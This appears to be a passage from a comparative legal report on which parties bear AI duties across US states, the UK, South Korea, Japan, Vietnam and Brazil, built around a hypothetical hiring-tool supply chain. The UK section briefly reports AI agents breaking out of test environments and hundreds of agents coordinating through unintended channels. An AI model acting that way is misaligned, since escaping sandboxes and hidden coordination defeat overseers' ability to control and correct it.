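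The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The August draft would give the rejected applicant much more information than the Act alone does. Employer E would have to explain the main reasons specifically, disclose the applicant's score if it was one of them, and identify the data behind it. Saying that the applicant didn't meet "internal standards" would not be enough.

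At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months after the final rules were published. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have adopted the final rules, which leaves companies less than a month to prepare.

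### Laws that bind mainly one party

California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, fall mainly on the business that uses the tool. They are part of the state's privacy law, so they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 people or households (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). An employer with revenue of $20 million and a few thousand applicants would normally fall outside California's rules but inside Colorado's, which have no minimum size.

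For California's rules to apply, the tool must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. The rules apply if Employer E automatically rejects everyone below the minimum score, but not if a recruiter who understands the score analyses it along with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. With that review, the tool could still materially influence the decision under Colorado law.

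Where the California rules do apply, they give people more control. A business must tell them in advance how the tool works, and must either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Employer E might not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, because California exempts tools that a business uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. To rely on the exemption, Employer E would need evidence about the tool that probably only Firm B has.

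Illinois puts the responsibility on employers through civil rights law. House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful for an employer to use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate on a protected ground, even unintentionally. Employer E could therefore be liable for a flaw that Firm B had concealed, and would have to try to recover its loss from Firm B under their contract. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for such employment decisions. Connecticut has a narrower rule. Mills reports that since October 2026 employers there have had to disclose in official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved.

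Chatbot laws usually bind the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on the same day as SB 26-189, requires operators to estimate users' ages, make clear that the chatbot is not human, and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Operators must also protect minors from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and report to the state every year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the law covers Firm B's careers chatbot, Firm B is the operator. The August draft rules might also make Lab A an operator if it developed the complete chatbot and licensed it to Firm B, because the rules treat licensing to a third party as offering a service to the public. California's companion chatbot law, in force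 since January 2026, also binds operators and lets harmed users sue them.

Texas applies the same prohibitions to developers and deployers but makes most of them depend on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes alone does not prove that intent. If the CV tool rejected older applicants because of a flaw neither company had noticed, neither would have broken this rule. Employer E would be liable if it deliberately set the tool to screen out people over 50, but Firm B generally would not be, because the Act protects a company when someone else misuses its system. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation the company cannot correct.

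## Who holds AI duties in the UK, which relies on sector regulators?

The UK has no general AI law and no law for frontier developers. Its AI duties come from laws on areas such as lending, medical devices and discrimination, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. These laws bind whoever carries out the regulated activity, usually the firm that uses the AI. In the hiring case, Employer E has most of the duties, Firm B has a few and Lab A has hardly any.

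### Five principles and no statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out this approach in March 2023 in a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
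- contestability and redress

The principles don't bind companies. Regulators apply them through their existing powers, so an unfair AI system has legal consequences only if it also breaks existing law, such as equality law. The government expected to introduce, after a trial period, a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but it has not done so.

The White Paper left existing law to determine who in the supply chain was responsible for what, because ministers thought it too soon to decide on liability. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It also conceded that general-purpose models don't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that organisations using them may be poorly placed to manage risks that come from the model. The government thought developers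 of the most capable models might eventually need binding duties, but it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

### What became of the frontier bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising to legislate on AI. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, quotes the new government's plan to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced such a bill. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the current session, announced 37 bills but no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would allow existing rules to be temporarily relaxed for companies testing new products, including AI.

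Ministers' language changed after several AI agents broke out of test environments over the summer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, who has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes requests to companies and plans for an international agreement, but no AI bill. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law because it could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had already described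 a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

The nearest thing to a developer duty is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens cybersecurity rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that regulated organisations would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours.

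On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. On Smith's (2026) much broader reading, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used an AI lab's model, the lab could come within the bill as a "critical supplier".

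Smith opposes the clause, so she has reason to stress its breadth. If she is right about it, the clause could create the UK's first AI-specific duties for a model developer. Those duties would apply only if a customer that provides an essential service used the model, so Lab A would have no duties under the clause for training a model that no such customer used, however capable it was. The bill was still before Parliament in early December, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December.

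### What three regulators require, and of whom

| Regulator | Duty-holder | Main duties | When Lab A is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Authorised financial firms and their senior managers | Deliver good outcomes for retail customers; control outsourced work | If it provides regulated financial services itself, or the Treasury designates it as a critical supplier |
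| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Manufacturers of medical devices, including software | Show that the device is safe and performs as intended; register it; report serious incidents | If it intends its product for a medical purpose |
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act 2023 | Providers of certain online services | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children | If it runs a covered service itself |

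The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI and has said it doesn't plan one. Suppose a lender uses a tool built on Lab A's model to decide loan applications. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, the lender must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. If the tool misjudges people with irregular incomes, the lender has to find that out and correct it. Outsourcing the work doesn't transfer this responsibility to the supplier.

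If the lender breaks the rules, the FCA can also take action against the senior manager in charge of lending personally, for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. It is uncertain what counts as reasonable when the manager can't see how the model works. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers about AI.

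Medical devices are the main exception to the rule that duties fall on the user. The manufacturer is the company that puts a device on the market under its own name, so its role resembles that of a provider under EU law. Before selling diagnostic software in Great Britain, the manufacturer must show that it meets safety and performance requirements, and an outside body must assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Once the software is in use, the manufacturer must monitor it and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

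Whether software is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. The MHRA said in 2023 that a large language model developed only for general purposes, with no claim of medical use, is unlikely to be a medical device. If Firm B adapts Lab A's model to read X-rays, Firm B is the device manufacturer. If a doctor instead pastes a patient's symptoms into Lab A's general chat assistant, there is probably no device manufacturer, and the doctor and the hospital are responsible for the result under ordinary negligence law.

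The duties Ofcom enforces under the Online Safety Act fall on whoever runs an online service with links to the UK. The Act was not written for chatbots, but Ofcom explained in November 2024 which ones it covers. A chatbot service is covered if users can share its output with other users, or if it searches several websites or databases. A service that publishes AI-generated pornography must check users' ages. A chatbot falls outside all of these categories if it has only one-to-one conversations with users, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography.

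Firm B would therefore have no duties under the Act for the simplest version of its careers chatbot. If Firm B added a board where jobseekers could post the chatbot's answers, it would have to assess the risk of illegal content on the board. Lab A would not share that duty, because Firm B controls who can use the board.

The Act's limits became clear in January 2026, when Ofcom began investigating the social network X over sexual images that people had made with the Grok chatbot. Ofcom could investigate X because users were sharing the images there. It said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate app, because the Act doesn't cover every chatbot. In February, the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties would then apply to Firm B for its simple careers chatbot and to Lab A for any chatbot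 it runs, but training a model would still not trigger them.

### Employer E and Lab A

Hiring has no sector regulator. The rejected applicant's main protection is the Equality Act 2010, which forbids employers to discriminate when hiring. This includes applying the same test to everyone if the test puts older people at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the test is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The applicant could take Employer E to an employment tribunal without proving that anyone intended to discriminate or explaining how the model works. Employer E also has duties under data protection law.

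Employer E can't defend itself by saying that Firm B built the tool. If older applicants pass much less often than younger ones, Employer E has to justify the cut-off score, even if the cause is training data it has never seen. Firm B is liable under the Equality Act only in narrower circumstances, such as when it knowingly helps Employer E to discriminate. A vendor that has never tested its tool on older applicants may not know enough to be liable. Firm B therefore has less legal reason to test the tool than Employer E does, although Firm B could test it once for all its customers.

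Lab A must obey general UK law, including copyright, data protection and contract law. But no UK law requires it, as a developer, to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework, or tell anyone that a model has escaped its control. Lab A's unreleased model makes it a frontier developer in California, but training the same model in London would give it no equivalent duty under UK law.

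### Testing by agreement

The government relies on its own AI Security Institute (AISI) to examine the most capable models. It founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, who told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that it works with developers to improve the security and alignment of their models before release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government.

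AISI's access to unreleased models depends on developers' consent. It can ask Lab A for early access, test whatever Lab A provides, recommend safeguards, and brief ministers. It can't require Lab A to hand over a model, report an incident, or delay a release. Lab A could release a model even if AISI concluded that it would give serious help to attackers. AISI can test a model without permission once its weights are public, but by then nobody can recall the copies.

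In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee values AISI's work but likewise stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, disclosure or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Voluntary cooperation may still have advantages. A company might show more to scientists who can't fine it, and AISI could start work without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model.

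The agent incidents show how much the government depends on what companies choose to disclose. Narayan's statement describes incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported. In one, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. He argued, perhaps rightly, that existing good security practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but no UK law specific to AI obliges a developer to follow such practice when testing a model. The government is now considering how to have serious incidents and near misses reported.

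### Whether existing regulators are enough

The government originally argued that AI raises different problems in different fields, and that the regulators who know a field should deal with them. The FCA understands lending and the MHRA understands clinical evidence, but a separate AI regulator would need to learn both. With a separate regulator, a device manufacturer might have to prove the safety of the same software twice. Principles are also easier to revise than a statute, which helps when the technology changes this quickly.

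In his October speech, Narayan also argued from history that protection takes expert institutions as well as laws. Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories early in the Industrial Revolution, but they achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate with just four inspectors. The example supports his point, but it also supports his critics, because the 1833 Act gave the inspectors a legal right to enter factories, and AISI has no such right.

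Reynolds's argument about access to models is harder to dismiss, since Britain depends on models from abroad. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU's stricter rules may explain the difference. But the UK had no AI statute, so its 7% must have other causes, and the figures don't show how much a short law on testing and incident reports would add to it.

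The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, made an early case against the approach in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It found that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, have no regulator or only partial coverage. Principles are of little use where there is no regulator to apply them. The institute also doubted whether existing regulators had the powers and resources to apply the principles.

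Its other main objection is that the approach pushes burdens down the supply chain. The businesses that use AI are responsible for the results, though many are small and can't inspect or repair the model. The few developers that could fix a fault at its source have no matching duty. In principle, users can pass the burden back to developers through their contracts. A large bank may persuade Lab A to share test results and accept some liability, but Employer E will probably have to accept standard terms. Several lenders may also each pay to investigate the same flaw in the same model.

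The Commons committee would go furthest in moving duties to developers. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain a model, verify a company's safety claims and stop a deployment. It wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but acknowledges that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the UK's jurisdiction. This is a serious difficulty, but it need not rule out such a duty, since the Online Safety Act already binds foreign services with UK users. Foreign developers could respond by withholding their models from the UK, though, and nobody knows how many would.

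The UK government's October budget promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", according to Martin (2026) in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. The consultation could lead to new duties for software vendors, a right for their customers to sue, or both. If the result covered AI products, Firm B, rather than Employer E, might have to pay for the loss when a security flaw in the CV tool exposed applicants' data.

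## What happens when one legal category covers both developers and deployers?

Employer E has most of the duties in the UK but probably none under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026. The Act places its duties on a single category, the "AI business operator", which the Ministry of Science and ICT interprets as covering companies that supply AI but not companies that only use it. Employer E counts as a customer whom the Act protects.

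### Operators, users and affected people

South Korea's AI Basic Act recognises two kinds of AI business operator. A *development operator* develops AI and provides it to others. A *utilisation operator* offers products or services that use a development operator's AI. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a company that does both counts as both.

Two other groups have no duties. A *user* receives an AI product or service, and an *affected person* is someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights it significantly affects.

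The Korean law firm Shin & Kim translates the second kind of operator, the utilisation operator, as "AI deployer", but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the two Korean kinds do not correspond to the EU's provider and deployer. A company is a utilisation operator only if it offers AI to someone else. The lawyer Lee's *Our Company Should Draw an "AI Map"* (2026) gives the example of an online shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model. A company whose staff use AI to summarise internal documents does not become an operator for that reason alone.

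The ministry's guideline also leaves out companies that sell what AI produces, such as an advertising agency that sells AI-generated pictures. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) applies the guideline to a hiring chain much like the one in this report. On that reading, Lab A is a development operator, and Firm B is both a development operator and a utilisation operator. Reseller D is a utilisation operator even though it does not change the product. Employer E is a user, and the applicant is an affected person.

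Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks the ministry has misread the Act. He argues that a company offering a service "by use of" someone else's AI sounds more like a deployer than a reseller, and that the legislature modeled the Act on the EU's. The guideline doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could agree with him. But the definition also requires the company to provide AI products or services, and Employer E doesn't provide either, so the ministry's reading is at least tenable for an ordinary employer.

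### Which operator owes which duty

The Act imposes nearly all its duties on "AI business operators" without specifying whether they are developers or deployers. The decree and guidelines largely determine which duties apply to each. The table shows the resulting division, based mainly on Park's analysis.

| Duty | Operator bound under the guidelines | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31: give notice of AI and label its output | Utilisation | User |
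| Article 32: manage the safety risks of the most powerful AI | Development | The public |
| Article 33: check whether AI is high-impact | Development | User |
| Article 34: manage the risks of high-impact AI | Both, with some tasks for only one | User |
| Article 35: try to assess the effects of high-impact AI on fundamental rights | Utilisation | Affected person |

An operator must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. The decree allows this notice to appear in the contract or manual, on the packaging or on the screen. Firm B would therefore tell Employer E, which already knows, but nobody would have to tell the applicant.

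An operator must also label generative AI output. A logo on the screen is enough while the content stays inside the service. Once a user can download or share the content, it needs either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark with at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic synthetic images, sound and video need a notice that people can clearly recognise.

If Employer E made a recruitment video with a synthetic celebrity, the company offering the video generator would have to label the video. Employer E would have no labelling duty because it only uses the generator. In the EU, Employer E would have to disclose that the video is a deepfake.

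**High-impact AI** is AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, gives "employment and loan assessments" as examples. The ministry's guideline narrows the hiring category to fully automated hiring. In January the ministry said that few uses apart from highly automated self-driving cars would currently qualify.

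The CV tool probably qualifies if it automatically rejects everyone below the cut-off, but it may not if a recruiter reviews the scores. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, says that someone would then have to establish how much the score influenced the decision, and that the test for this is unclear (Kim, 2026, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*). Firm B's duties may therefore depend on how Employer E organises its hiring, which Firm B doesn't control.

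Operators providing high-impact AI must have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. They must also arrange human oversight and keep records. The ministry's guideline divides this work into 23 items. According to Park's table, 17 of these bind both kinds of operator. Some of the remaining six fall to the company with the relevant knowledge. For example, the development operator prepares the overview of the training data, while the utilisation operator writes and carries out the policy on explanations.

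The shared duties include monitoring the system in operation, collecting feedback and training people. Firm B can build a button that stops the CV tool, but it can't supervise recruiters in Employer E's office. Park also finds it unclear whether these duties apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, so Lab A can't be sure whether it has any of them for the CV tool.

Firm B must also "endeavour" to assess how the tool affects people's fundamental rights. It faces no penalty if it doesn't, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, so Firm B has a commercial reason to do it. Firm B would have to guess how its customers will use the tool, whereas the EU places this duty on certain deployers, which know how they will use it.

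Article 32 applies to the most powerful AI systems, those whose training took at least 10^26 computing operations. Under the decree, a system is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The development operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The model behind the CV tool is too small to qualify, but Lab A's newer model could if Lab A released it in South Korea. Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model had reached the threshold.

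### A year without fines

The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally postpone investigations and fines during that period, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced any fine under the Act.

Even after the grace period, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine an operator for failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative when the Act requires a foreign company to have one, or ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglected its risk management plan would therefore first receive an order, and the ministry could fine it only if it disobeyed.

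Companies are still working out what the Act requires. *Gaps in Interpretation Across the AI Basic Act* (Cho, 2026) reports that 212 of the 461 questions submitted online to the ministry's help desk by September were about transparency. *Regulating Even In-House AI?* (*Busan Ilbo*, 2026) reports that in late October the ministry had still not issued two notices on how to comply with the duties for high-impact AI and for the most powerful systems. The ministry had published drafts of the notices in March and July.

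### Employer E beside an EU deployer

South Korea's Act doesn't require Employer E to carry out the oversight, monitoring and notices that it would have to as an EU deployer, though other Korean laws, such as data protection law, still apply. The difference is smaller for now because the EU's high-risk duties haven't started, but the Korean duties on suppliers already apply.

The gap could be wider if Employer E built the tool itself. In the EU, it would be both provider and deployer. In South Korea, Kang warns, a bank that screens loans with its own AI might argue that it is neither kind of operator, because it provides loans to its customers and uses the AI only internally. Kang doesn't endorse this reading and wants the legislature to rule it out. If this reading is correct, no one in the supply chain is an operator, and the loan applicant has even less protection than someone whose bank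 bought its software from a vendor.

South Korea also lacks a rule on what happens after an AI system is modified. Employer E might become a provider under EU law if it retrained the CV tool on its own past hires. Neither the Korean Act nor the guidelines specify whether Firm B would remain responsible for the altered tool.

The government has accepted some of these criticisms. In its final action plan, published in February 2026, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy tells the ministry to amend the Act to protect affected people rather than users, and to clarify how the Act divides duties among developers, distributors and deployers. Park's praise for the plan is not independent, since he is a member of the council and led the drafting of a proposal that this part of the plan drew on.

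By September a working group was drafting the amendments, and the ministry planned to pursue them in the fourth quarter (ZDNet Korea, *AI Basic Act Study Group Starts Drafting*, 2026). In November, the council decided that amending the Act and other existing laws should generally come before writing new ones (Kim, *AI Legislation to Start with Existing Laws*, 2026). Members of the National Assembly have also proposed amendments. One bill would require developers to add machine-readable marks and service operators to add visible labels, much as the EU divides the work between providers and deployers (Ahn, *From Managing High-Risk AI to Relaxing Labels*, 2026).

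### Japan's broad category with light duties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has an even broader category than South Korea's. It covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone else who uses AI in business. Lab A, Firm B and Employer E all belong to it.

Developers and deployers must both try to use AI actively to make their business more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice, but the Act contains no fines. If the CV tool turned out to disadvantage older applicants, the government could advise Employer E to change it, but the Act gives it no power to order the change.

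Japan's voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first published in April 2024, distinguish three roles. The developer builds AI models and systems, the provider turns them into products or services, and the business user uses those products or services in its work. Under the guidelines, Lab A would examine its training data and test the model. Firm B would check the finished tool and explain its proper use, and Employer E would use the tool as Firm B intended and watch for bias in its inputs. A company in several roles follows the advice for each.

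### Vietnam and Brazil separate the roles

Vietnam chose separate roles in binding law. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, defines five:

- A developer designs, trains or fine-tunes a model or system and directly controls the technical methods, training data or model weights.
- A provider puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, whoever built it.
- A deployer uses a system under its control for professional or commercial purposes.
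- A user interacts directly with a system or uses its output.
- An affected person is someone whose rights or interests the system affects.

Unlike the EU, Vietnam separates building a system from selling it under one's own name. Firm B does both, so it is a developer and a provider. Before release, the provider classifies the system as high, medium or low risk, and the deployer can rely on that classification. If Employer E later changes the CV tool in a way that creates a new or higher risk, it must work with Firm B to classify the tool again. This avoids some of the disputes that arise in the EU over whether a customer has become a provider, but it requires Firm B to cooperate on a change it may not have wanted.

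Vietnam's law also requires the deployer to pay first when a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has managed and operated it properly. The deployer must compensate the injured person, and can then recover the money from the provider or developer if their contract allows it. An applicant with such a claim wouldn't need to find out whether the fault began with Lab A or Firm B. Employer E would need to have negotiated a contract term that let it recover the money from them.

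Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 also distinguishes between developers, distributors and "appliers", which are roughly the EU's deployers. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, and Park lists it as under review in the Chamber of Deputies in 2026. The Senate's version treats recruitment as high-risk and gives affected people rights to an explanation and to challenge a decision. It assigns the impact assessment to "the developer or the applier" that introduces the system to the market, so even a law with separate roles can leave two companies to settle which of them does the assessment.

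| | South Korea (ministry's reading) | Japan (voluntary guidelines) | Vietnam | Brazil (Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Development operator | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Firm B | Both kinds of operator | Provider, and developer of the tool | Developer and provider | Developer |
| Employer E | User | Business user | Deployer | Applier |

### Whether one category is enough

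One advantage of a single category is that a regulator that finds a dangerous product doesn't first have to prove whether its supplier is a provider or a distributor, which can be hard because AI companies often do several things at once. The law is also more likely to cover a new kind of business, such as a firm that compresses other companies' models and offers them to customers, without an amendment.

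The main objection is that several companies may have to do the same work. Suppose the CV tool gives older applicants lower scores because of a flaw in Lab A's model. Firm B and Reseller D both have to identify and analyse that risk, and so does Lab A if the high-impact duties apply to it. They may pay for three versions of the same test. Or each may assume another has done it, since the Act doesn't specify who should do it first. The Act reduces duplication in some fields by accepting compliance with other laws, including those on digital medical products and self-driving cars, but this exemption doesn't cover hiring tools.

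The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, complains that the Act requires development operators only to make an effort to give utilisation operators the information they need. It wants a firm duty to hand over information on risk management and explanations, to replace the current duty to publish some of it. It also proposes that a company that turns ordinary office software into a high-impact service should be responsible for managing the resulting risk. Its members would benefit from narrower duties, but both proposals would give the work to the company best placed to do it.

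A proposed Korean law to protect users of AI services drew similar complaints. At a debate described in iNews24's *AI User Protection Law Takes Shape* (2026), an internet industry representative warned that service providers could become responsible for technical features they can't change.

A legislature could keep one category and make each operator responsible for what it controls. That would remove much of the duplication, but companies would then argue about control instead of roles, often after the harm had happened. The EU has such arguments too, as the uncertainty over "substantial modification" shows, but they mostly concern companies that change a product or its purpose. South Korea's difficulty arises in the ordinary case, where an employer buys a hiring tool and uses it as the vendor intended.

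The single category also helps explain why South Korea left Employer E out. If the ministry had treated every business that uses AI as an operator, a small firm with one hiring tool could have owed many of the same duties as the tool's maker. The ministry avoided this by excluding users, while Japan included them and kept the duties light. Lawmakers who separate the roles have a third choice. They can give employers a short list of tasks that employers are able to perform.

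The case for separate roles is therefore strongest for detailed duties such as testing, keeping records and overseeing decisions. It is weaker for simple prohibitions such as Texas's ban on intentional discrimination, which any company can obey without knowing what the others have done.

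## Why did these jurisdictions choose different duty-holders?

Firm B has most of the duties for the CV tool in the EU and South Korea, while Employer E has most of them in the UK. Economists who study law say a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That test is useful for judging these laws, but judging by the drafting records, other things seem to have influenced them more.

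### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, began applying economics to accident law in the 1960s. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system. He proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on that comparison. Courts normally ask instead whether the defendant was careless.

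Some Italian judges have reasoned this way. In 2003 a court in Venice held public authorities liable after a girl fell against a glass wall in her school gym. The court reasoned partly that the authorities could have invested in precautions and taken out insurance, while the girl could have avoided the accident only by skipping the class.

In the hiring case, suppose Firm B sells the CV tool to 300 employers, and there is a 10% chance that the tool marks down older applicants, costing those applicants $3 million in lost pay. The expected loss is $300,000. Firm B can test for the flaw once for $60,000, while separate tests by each employer would cost $2,000 each, or $600,000 in total. If a test always finds the flaw and the repair is cheap, Firm B's test is well worth running, but the employers' tests would cost twice as much as the expected loss they prevent.

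In theory, the employers could each pay Firm B $200 to run the test. If such bargains were easy, it would matter less where the law put the duty. But Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, list the usual obstacles to bargains among many parties, including people who wait for others to pay. The applicants, who would suffer the loss, are not parties to the contract.

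Kennedy and Fisher also stress that Calabresi and Melamed treated efficiency as only one consideration, alongside the distribution of gains and losses and other concerns of justice. Vietnam's rule that the deployer pays first may not put the cost on the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but it gives the injured person someone to claim from.

### The answer depends on the harm

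The cheapest avoider needs control over the cause of the harm, information about the risk, and the capacity to pay and comply. A court or regulator must also be able to reach it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) uses similar factors to compare lawsuits with safety rules. Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when the party at fault couldn't pay for all the damage or might never be sued. A company worth $1 billion that could cause $10 billion of damage would lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

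| Harm | Who controls the cause | Who has the information | Who can best pay and comply | Who is easiest to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model helps someone build a weapon | Lab A | Lab A, from its tests | Lab A, though perhaps not for all the damage | Lab A, where it is based |
| The CV tool marks down older applicants | Lab A and Firm B | Firm B before the sale, Employer E afterwards | Lab A or Firm B | Employer E |
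| A recruiter ignores an instruction to check low scores | Employer E | Employer E | Employer E | Employer E |
| The careers chatbot gives illegal answers | Lab A through training, Firm B through filters | Firm B, from complaints | Lab A | Firm B, if Lab A is abroad |

Lab A is the obvious duty-holder in the weapon case, and Employer E is the obvious one in the case of the careless recruiter. In the age-bias case, the party that is easiest to sue is different from the party that can repair the tool.

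Writers who apply Calabresi's test to AI therefore reach different answers. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the test can point to the original developer even when someone else adds the dangerous part. She relies on a US Supreme Court case in which a company sold turbines without asbestos and another manufacturer added asbestos parts. The court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn, because it was often better placed to warn than the parts maker. By analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learns that customers are fine-tuning the model on images of child abuse.

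The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers a stockbroker that breaks securities law while using a general-purpose model. It thinks the broker is much more likely than the developer to be the party that can prevent the violation at the lowest cost, since the broker has a compliance team and the developer has no special knowledge of the broker's business. Both arguments seem sound for the harms they cover.

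The test is also easy to misapply. Segal (2026) warns in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that the person closest to the injury, such as a doctor or loan officer, often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has little control over the system that caused it. Segal would concentrate liability on whoever can observe and manage the risk across all users. For the CV tool, that would usually be Firm B or Lab A, not the recruiter.

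### Teichmann's four principles

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control, foreseeability and capability closely match control, information and capacity in Calabresi's test.

Assigning duties to whoever benefits is more about fairness than cost. If AI saves a bank money on credit checks, Teichmann thinks the bank should spend some of the savings on compliance, even if another company could do the work more cheaply. He also gives a practical reason for leaving some duties with deployers. If providers had them all, a deployer might use a product recklessly because the provider had certified it.

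Teichmann's view that the EU AI Act largely follows these principles and gives nobody tasks they cannot perform is too generous. Employer E benefits from the CV tool and controls its use, but may be unable to tell whether Firm B's instructions are adequate. The principles are also not ranked for cases in which they conflict.

Teichmann also discusses enforcement. The EU gave the Commission direct power over model providers because they are few and often based outside the EU. It also wanted to avoid repeating its experience with data protection, where Ireland's regulator had in effect determined the pace of enforcement across Europe.

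*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to invest in prevention. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* likewise opposes giving one party the whole burden, though it would keep the regulated user, such as a bank, primarily responsible.

*Data Governance* also claims that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the many parties behind an AI agent. This may be true of agents, but it is not true of AI decisions generally, because Colorado's 2026 Act divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 2026).

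### How general-purpose models entered the EU Act

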